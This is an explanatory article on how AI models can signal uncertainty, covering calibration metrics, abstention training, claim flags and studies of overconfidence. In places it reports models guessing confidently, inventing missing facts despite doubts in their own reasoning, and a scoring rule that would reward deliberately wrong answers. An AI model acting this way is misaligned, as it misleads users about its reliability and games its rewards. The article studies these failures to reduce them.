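# Interim ways for AI assistants to signal uncertainty before their stated confidence is reliable

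## What are the four interim measures, and why are they needed?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so readers can seldom tell the difference from the wording. An assistant can also state how likely its answer is to be right, in words ("fairly sure") or as a number ("90%"), which is called its verbal confidence. If verbal confidence were reliable on every subject, users would know which answers to act on and which to check, but it isn't yet. Developers can already use four interim measures as partial substitutes: training a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, retrieving and citing sources, flagging claims that a checker cannot support, and showing confidence scores only in domains where someone has tested them.

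Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for the starting dose of trientine for a nine-year-old with Wilson disease, a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. Without any of these measures, the assistant gives a dose in milligrams and perhaps says it is 95% confident. An assistant with trained abstention might say that it does not know the pediatric dose and suggest asking a pharmacist. An assistant that retrieves sources would look up the drug's prescribing information and give the dose with a link beside it.

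Claim flags mark single statements. The reply might explain what trientine does, give the dose and list the blood tests to order, with a visible mark only on the dose because the checker found no adequate evidence for it. The doctor would see a domain-restricted score, say 74%, only if the developer had compared such scores with known answers on children's doses. If the developer had tested them only on common adult medicines, the doctor would see no score.

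### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of calibration without discrimination, in which a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the doctor tell a right dose from a wrong one, because both are given at 60%.

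The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The model that always gives 60% ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it gave 99% to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1.0 and a developer could separate the two groups with a cut-off at 98%, but anyone who took the 97% literally would be badly misled.

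To measure calibration, researchers often report the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that gave 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would have a Brier score of 0. The Brier score therefore depends on how well a model discriminates between right and wrong answers, as well as on its calibration.

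When a system can decline questions, its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. An assistant that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 12 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 15%. Raising the confidence required for an answer lowers coverage. Whether it also lowers risk depends on discrimination. If the assistant reports 60% confidence for every answer, any cut-off lets through either all of them or none.

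These distinctions explain why the interim measures can help before verbal confidence is reliable. Abstention needs a score that ranks answers well, even if the number itself is far off. Citations let the reader check the answer against a source outside the model, and claim flags rely on a similar comparison with evidence. Only the domain-restricted score has to be calibrated, and only on the class of questions where the developer has measured it.

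### Where a confidence score can come from

Verbal confidence is one of several confidence estimators. Of the alternatives, token probability takes the least computation. It scores an answer by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. This score is less informative when the model reasons in writing first, because once it has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a small reasoning model answering HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Token probability ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36, meaning the scores were off by 36 percentage points on average.

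A developer can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "true". This measures correctness more directly than the answer's token probabilities, which partly reflect how predictable the wording is. However, the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote the answer.

To measure semantic entropy, the system generates several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is the share of samples in each group. The entropy is zero if ten samples all give the same dose, and about 1.6 if they are spread evenly over five doses. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Generating several answers per question takes extra compute, and the method misses any error that the model repeats consistently.

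Finally, a probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether its answers are correct. Probes require access to these activations, which outside users of commercial models do not have. They can also be weak; the linear probe that Damani and colleagues trained reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA.

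Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual question answering and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods, models and tasks. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Confidence scores with AUROCs in this range are informative, but a strict cut-off on them also discards many correct answers.

### Verbal confidence in 2026

Current models have a mixed record, which depends heavily on the questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested verbal confidence directly by putting 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 frontier models, three times each. Fifty questions required picturing physical scenes, 50 required precise arithmetic, 50 asked for specific words from well-known books, and 50 asked for practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given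 day. Models had to answer each question with a letter and a probability.

A model that guessed at random among four options and reported 25% confidence each time would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about level with the only human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367 despite being among the newest models tested, so newer models don't always score better. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation.

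In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked at how the error varies with difficulty. They preregistered their analysis, committing to it in advance, and tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six question sets. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test and when judging whether supplied answers were true or hallucinated, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

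Because those sets differ in more than difficulty, the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For the 1-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, and the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, it averaged 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Confidence changed with difficulty, but less than accuracy did, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people and call the hard-easy effect.

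A flat correction therefore won't work, because subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would fix the average but make it less accurate on easy questions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, tracked difficulty much better. Their stated confidence correlated with the real probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

Good calibration on one set of questions also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-written questions, selected because earlier models failed them. When the benchmark first appeared, models got under 10% right, with calibration errors above 80%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* now has a top accuracy of 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. Much of that improvement comes from higher accuracy alone, since a model that claimed 100% confidence in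 every answer and got 54.8% right would have an error of about 45. Another entry, which Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has 46.44% accuracy and an error of 51. Claiming 100% every time would have given it an error of about 54. So a model that tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench was barely better calibrated on these harder questions than one that always claims to be sure. The two tests use different prompts and error measures, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

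Newer flagship models also differ in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents, with three runs per question. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90–100% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 82.9% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same band, with 94.5% average stated confidence and 94.8% accuracy, but its 20 answers in the 80–89% band were right only 65% of the time. The grading program sometimes rejected correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably somewhat smaller than measured.

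A model can be very overconfident and still rank its chances usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at 50% or better, and state its chance of settling each one before trying. On the 87 valid problems, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, far worse than the 0.09 it would have received by forecasting 10% for every problem. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the problems the model rated highest.

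There is some evidence of progress between model generations. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether a text is faithful to its source, and the newer models' verdicts agree better with their own stated confidence. However, this only shows consistency on one narrow task, and a consistent model can still be wrong.

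### The gap between internal signal and stated number

A model's stated confidence may be unreliable because the model has no internal information about its own errors, or because it has that information but the information doesn't reach the text. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three families of open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They asked one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, questions that didn't mention confidence, and trained a probe to predict how often it would get each question right over 50 attempts. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. They trained another probe to predict the confidence that the model would state.

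Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this result suggests that, when stating its confidence, the model makes little use of the signal that predicts its accuracy. When the model was asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the two directions pointed in opposing ways, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

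Miao and Ungar then used the probe to read the accuracy signal and added a vector to the activations to move the stated confidence toward it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Yona and colleagues are more pessimistic about such repairs. They point out that probes for truthfulness generalize poorly to new kinds of questions, and that models make some factual errors with high internal confidence, in which case the activations contain no warning for a readout to recover. Both accounts may be partly right, since a better readout might remove some of the overconfidence but leave the consistent errors. Michael and colleagues found a 0.94 correlation in larger reasoning models, which suggests that the disconnect in small models may not fully carry over to larger ones.

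### What training for calibrated confidence has achieved

Standard training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model outputs an answer and a confidence q, and receives

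reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is again 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. At 50% the figures are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it comes to p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Not every scoring rule favors the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give reliably wrong answers.

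On HotpotQA, RLCR cut a seven-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.37 under standard training to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under standard training). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On six question sets outside the training domain, the calibration error with RLCR was 0.21, well below the 0.46 under standard training but seven times the error on HotpotQA.

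*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the remaining error to the confidence levels that models state before calibration training. At that stage, the three models examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards only what the model outputs, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

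Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. For a question solved 20 times out of 50, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. These targets average out to the true rate of 0.4 and still separate right from wrong. The training set then includes equal numbers of examples at each target value, so that the model practices the whole range. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical and eight general question sets:

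| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34.4 points | 0.72 | 46.9 points | 0.66 |
| Rewards for correctness only | 31.5 points | 0.73 | 51.5 points | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 14.5 points | 0.82 | 31.2 points | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 points | 0.86 | 18.2 points | 0.71 |

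CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning nearly halved the calibration error on the general sets, to 25.5 points. But AUROC there fell to 0.61, which means its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, moving it closer to the model that always gives 60%.

Other successors report similar limits. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLCR has a lower calibration error than the newer method, CARE, on familiar questions but loses that advantage on unfamiliar ones, and that RLCR's confidence stays clustered at high values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate readout for the confidence value instead of having the model state it in words.

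Small models can thus learn to state calibrated confidence on the subjects they trained on, but that calibration does not yet transfer reliably to other subjects. Wang and colleagues combined CalibSFT with five reinforcement-learning methods, and the best results on the general question sets were a calibration error of 17 points and an AUROC of 0.74. A doctor asking about trientine cannot tell from a stated confidence of 90% whether the question resembles those the developer used to train and test the model's confidence.

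## How is a model trained to say "I don't know"?

To abstain, a model only needs to rank its answers moderately well by how likely they are to be correct. But most models still answer nearly every question, largely because developers train and compare them on tests where guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

### The incentive to guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in exams because blanks earn nothing. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

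The team checked ten benchmarks from widely followed leaderboards and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply out of ten. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that fails to help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations, so "I don't know" can still score lower than a made-up answer.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini answers 16.0% correctly, but o4-mini gives wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

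A model also guesses before anyone trains it to do otherwise. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained this way will state some falsehoods even if the text contains no errors and includes many people saying that they don't know. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can remove many of these errors, but if it does so by teaching the model to abstain, the model's accuracy score usually falls.

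### How a penalty sets the threshold

Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, and the same remedy works for models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, answering pays when the chance of being right is above 1/2. With L = 9, it pays above 9/10.

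A developer can also choose the threshold first. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, the developer sets the penalty L to t/(1 − t), because L/(1 + L) then equals t. A threshold of 75%, for instance, needs a penalty of 3.

Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of giving the right trientine dose for the nine-year-old. With L = 1, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so it should give the dose. With L = 9, answering earns 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points on average, so it should decline. Whoever sets L is deciding how much worse a wrong dose is than no dose.

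Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t, then answering gives a higher expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, is above t.

The calculation gives the best policy for a model that knows its own chance of being right. Training may not produce that policy, and researchers have tried three main methods.

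### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels

Supervised fine-tuning is the oldest of the three. A developer prepares the replies a model should give and trains it to imitate them. The developer first has to find out which questions the model can't answer correctly. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, does this by asking the model the training questions and comparing its answers with reference answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, reproduced R-Tuning to compare it with newer methods. In their version, each training reply contains the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered the question correctly, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. At test time, the researchers count every reply marked "unsure" as an abstention.

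The labels describe the model only as it was when the developer tested it. Further training changes which questions the model can answer, so the developer has to collect the labels again, which is expensive.

### Reinforcement learning with three rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training question several times, a grader scores every attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike fixed labels, this feedback changes with the model's abilities because the attempts come from the current version of the model.

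TruthRL, the best-known method of this kind, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Here L = 1, so the ideal model would answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues place the 2025 method Reinforced Hesitation in the same family because it also rewards abstention directly during reinforcement learning.

A developer can try to move the threshold above which a model answers instead of abstaining by changing the reward for abstaining, r. If a right answer gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is more than r when p is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5 should therefore produce a model that answers when p is above 25%, and setting it to +0.5 should produce one that answers when p is above 75%.

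### Abstaining from part of an answer

R-Tuning and TruthRL treat a reply as a single unit, but a long reply can be mostly right and wrong in one place. HALT, which Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, trains a model to keep the parts it can get right and leave out the rest. It builds the training replies in four steps:

1. The pretrained model answers a training question, with four other questions and answers as examples of the format.
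2. A program splits the answer into fragments, such as single facts, steps of a proof or lines of code.
3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, compares the fragments with a reference answer or article and finds the wrong ones.
4. The program removes what is wrong, and the remaining text becomes the reply that the model learns to give.

The fourth step depends on whether the fragments build on each other. In a biography each fact stands alone, so HALT deletes the wrong facts and keeps the others, without marking the deletions. In a mathematical solution, later steps depend on earlier ones, so HALT cuts the text at the first error and writes "Unsure from here". The experiments treated medical answers like mathematical solutions. If the model's draft about trientine explained the drug correctly and then got the dose wrong, the training reply would keep the explanation but replace the dose and everything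 after it, including any correct advice about blood tests, with "Unsure from here".

HALT never trains the model on a fact it failed to produce by itself, because earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it hallucinate more. R-Tuning may have this problem, since its training replies include the correct answers to questions the model got wrong.

HALT also lets developers adjust how cautious the model is. The model writes several drafts for each question, and the developer chooses whether to build the training reply from a better or a worse one. Worse drafts lead to shorter training replies and a more cautious model, but each level of caution requires its own training run.

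At its most cautious setting, HALT raised the share of correct fragments from 51% to 87% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding. It also made replies less complete, where completeness is the number of correct fragments in a reply divided by the number a full answer needs. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), the preprint of the same work, gives completeness as 53% of the level under standard fine-tuning in one place and simply as 25% in another. These figures are compatible if standard fine-tuning reaches a completeness of about 47%, which is plausible for a model whose fragments are right half the time.

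On that reading, if full answers to a group of questions need 100 fragments, the standard model gives about 47 correct and 45 wrong, while the HALT model gives about 25 correct and 4 wrong. The HALT model avoids roughly two errors for every correct fragment it leaves out, which is worthwhile for drug doses but not for brainstorming.

Evaluators can still dislike the replies of a model trained this way. GPT-5 compared replies from a less cautious HALT model with those of the base model. It chose HALT's replies 66% of the time for biographies, but only 42–45% of the time in mathematics, coding and medicine, probably because they were less complete. A developer who selects models by such comparisons would again reward guesses.

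A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain", so the user can decide whether to check them. In mathematics, medicine and coding, its replies were about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning, and the unmarked fragments were about as reliable as ordinary HALT output.

### Does abstention training teach a model when to abstain?

Studies of abstention training usually report a single score, such as accuracy or the share of questions answered wrongly, and that score can mislead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

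Their comparison, published in October 2026, therefore holds coverage fixed. It compares abstention training with selective answering, in which the model answers every question and a separate confidence estimator withholds the answers that score below a threshold. The researchers measured the coverage of a model trained to abstain, set the threshold so that selective answering had the same coverage, and compared the two risks. They did this for three models with seven to eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) on three sets of short factual questions, which the models answered without access to sources.

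At equal coverage, a method can have lower risk for only two reasons. It may turn wrong answers into right ones, which the researchers call answering ability, or it may do better at withholding the answers that would have been wrong, which they call distinguishing ability. If c is coverage and r₀ is the share of questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything, then

risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

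A is the net number of errors the method corrects, as a share of the questions it answers. D is the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The first term and the factor (1 − c)/c are the same for both methods, so any difference in risk comes from A or D.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the original Qwen2.5-7B gets about 398 of every 1,000 questions wrong. After training with TruthRL, it answers 727 and declines 273. Selective answering can be applied to the original model using semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. If it also declines 273 questions, 237 of them are ones the model would have gotten wrong. That leaves 161 errors among 727 answers, a risk of 22.1%.

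TruthRL abstains on about 235 of the questions that the original model got wrong, almost the same number. Training also corrected 45 more answers than it made wrong, which leaves about 118 errors and a risk of 16.2%. TruthRL has the lower risk because the model has learned more answers or become better at recalling them. It is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

Averaged over all nine combinations of model and question set, 84.29% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure for selective answering with semantic entropy was almost the same, at 84.64%. Weaker estimators gave lower figures, 74.84% when the model judged whether its own answer was true and 59.47% with token probability. Comparing TruthRL only with token probability would have made it seem that the model had learned to recognize its own errors unusually well.

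If better answers explain the advantage, a developer could train for them directly. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). In the first stage, reinforcement learning gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. In the second stage, a confidence estimator scores each answer, and the system replaces those below a threshold with an abstention. The developer can change the threshold without retraining.

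The table gives average risk over the nine combinations. Each row uses the coverage of the trained method named in it. UCPO is a 2026 reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining as training goes on.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
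| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO do worse than TAPS, a filter on the original model that requires no further training of the model. TruthRL comes closer to TAPS. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three tested. TAPS was about five points ahead on Qwen3-8B and 0.3 points behind on the other two models. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, TAPS and TruthRL performed about equally.

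The main practical reason to use TAPS is therefore its adjustable threshold. A company could use the same model with a strict threshold for questions about drug doses and a loose threshold for film trivia.

A filter on whole answers has drawbacks. Semantic entropy required ten extra answers per question. A probe adds almost no computation, but the developer must train it on answers already marked right or wrong, and retrain it whenever the model changes, because training for accuracy often weakens a model's confidence signals. After such training in Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the other estimators that need no training often became much worse at ranking answers, while a newly trained probe held up well. A model trained to abstain needs neither extra answers nor a probe once it is in use. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models and short answers, and a filter on whole answers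 can't do what HALT does within a long answer.

### Why trained models get stuck at one answer rate

Retraining a TruthRL model with a different reward for abstaining has little effect on how often it answers, although in theory a developer could use the reward to adjust this. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should set the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions. The share answered varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on questions about lesser-known entities, it rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward increased, although a higher reward for abstaining should make a model answer less often.

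The error rates suggest that different thresholds between 25% and 75% would select different questions. If the models were nearly always either sure or ignorant, any threshold in that range would select the same questions, and a model that answered only above 75% would be wrong at most 25% of the time. The models trained with r = +0.5 were wrong in 28.1% of their answers on average, and the Llama model in 38.8%.

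A second experiment started from r = −1, where an abstention is penalized as much as an error, and the models answered almost everything. At r = −0.9, a model should decline only questions it has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly, yet coverage dropped abruptly. Raising r further to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 changed little, and coverage sometimes went back up.

Part of the explanation is GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in these experiments. GRPO scores a group of attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are wrong and one is an abstention. If r = 0, the abstention is 0.8 above the average and each error is 0.2 below it. If r = −0.9, the distances shrink to 0.08 and 0.02, but the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the scores after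 division are the same in both cases. On questions the model keeps getting wrong, a tiny advantage for abstaining therefore has the same effect as a large one. The size of r matters only when the group also contains a correct answer.

Once a model abstains in all its attempts at a question, every attempt earns the same reward, so comparing them provides no signal for changing the model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues (2026) that traces the collapse to this loss of signal. Che and colleagues also found that the penalty for straying from the model's original behavior fades. Nothing then pulls the model back toward answering, even if it has since become able to answer.

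A filter on top of a TruthRL model can make it decline more questions but not fewer, because the model has produced no answer to the questions it declined. TAPS has a candidate answer for every question, so adjusting its threshold can make it decline more or fewer.

### Questions that have no answer

The methods so far concern questions that have an answer the model may not know. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as stated. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both kinds, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't state her weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern the unknown future or depend on personal opinion.

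Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining, and training for reasoning made models worse at it. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers removed the facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented them. Some gave a definite answer even though their written reasoning included doubts. Allowing more reasoning generally raised accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention further.

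Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one open model, Tülu 3, through the stages of its training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, made the model abstain less often. A likely cause is the incentive to guess, since only an attempt can earn a reward in that stage, as in an exam.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure may not hold for current ones. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the underlying problem persists, at least in small models, though it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. It tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including two Qwen 3.5 models. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for a small Gemma 3.

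Nguyen and colleagues also studied how a model internally decides whether to answer or abstain. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible next token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had usable information about which questions they couldn't answer.

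To find where the margin comes from, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's internal components and used an optimization procedure to open or close them. Typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those that push toward answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that push toward abstaining are mostly in the last fifth of the network, where the push toward answering is often already too strong to reverse. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold still left the model answering many unanswerable questions.

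A small classifier that reads these components made better use of the model's information than the model did, as a separate program also did with TAPS. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. It also beat the model's own decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two question sets outside its training data.

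The circuit explains failures only on unanswerable questions. A question about a child's dose of trientine does have an answer, and a model that misremembers it may have no internal sign of the error.

### What prompting alone achieves

Most companies that build on a commercial model can't retrain it or read its activations, but they can write instructions for it. The simplest instruction is to say "I don't know" when uncertain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the effect of this instruction unpredictable on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and the older Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

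I-CALM uses a longer prompt with three parts: a request for a confidence score with each answer, a list of five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, and a statement of the payoffs. In the main experiment, these were +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only above a 70% chance of being right. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess so they could see what it had withheld.

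With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that would have been right. The plain instruction lowered the error rate further, to 22%, but kept only 47% of the right answers.

A simpler filter did slightly better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini. Keeping the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence gave a risk of 32%. On the other two models, I-CALM had the lower risk at equal coverage.

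The models don't appear to calculate with the payoffs. Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should make GPT-5 mini answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but the share of its errors that it withheld stayed at about 47%. They then returned the penalty to 1 and raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, so that abstaining always scored higher than answering. GPT-5 mini became more cautious, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The prompt makes abstention more attractive but doesn't set a specific confidence threshold.

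Larger models respond better to stated stakes, but they are still overconfident. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how much credit an abstention would earn. With one exception, the models abstained more as the required confidence rose. But when the required confidence was 75% or 90%, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

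The researchers then added a check: the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the stakes were stated, this raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. On the ordinary version of the test, which counts only correct answers, the check lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42.

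## How many correct answers does abstention cost?

A model that withholds its doubtful answers also withholds some correct ones. How many depends mainly on how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Estimates range from a few percent of the correct answers to more than half.

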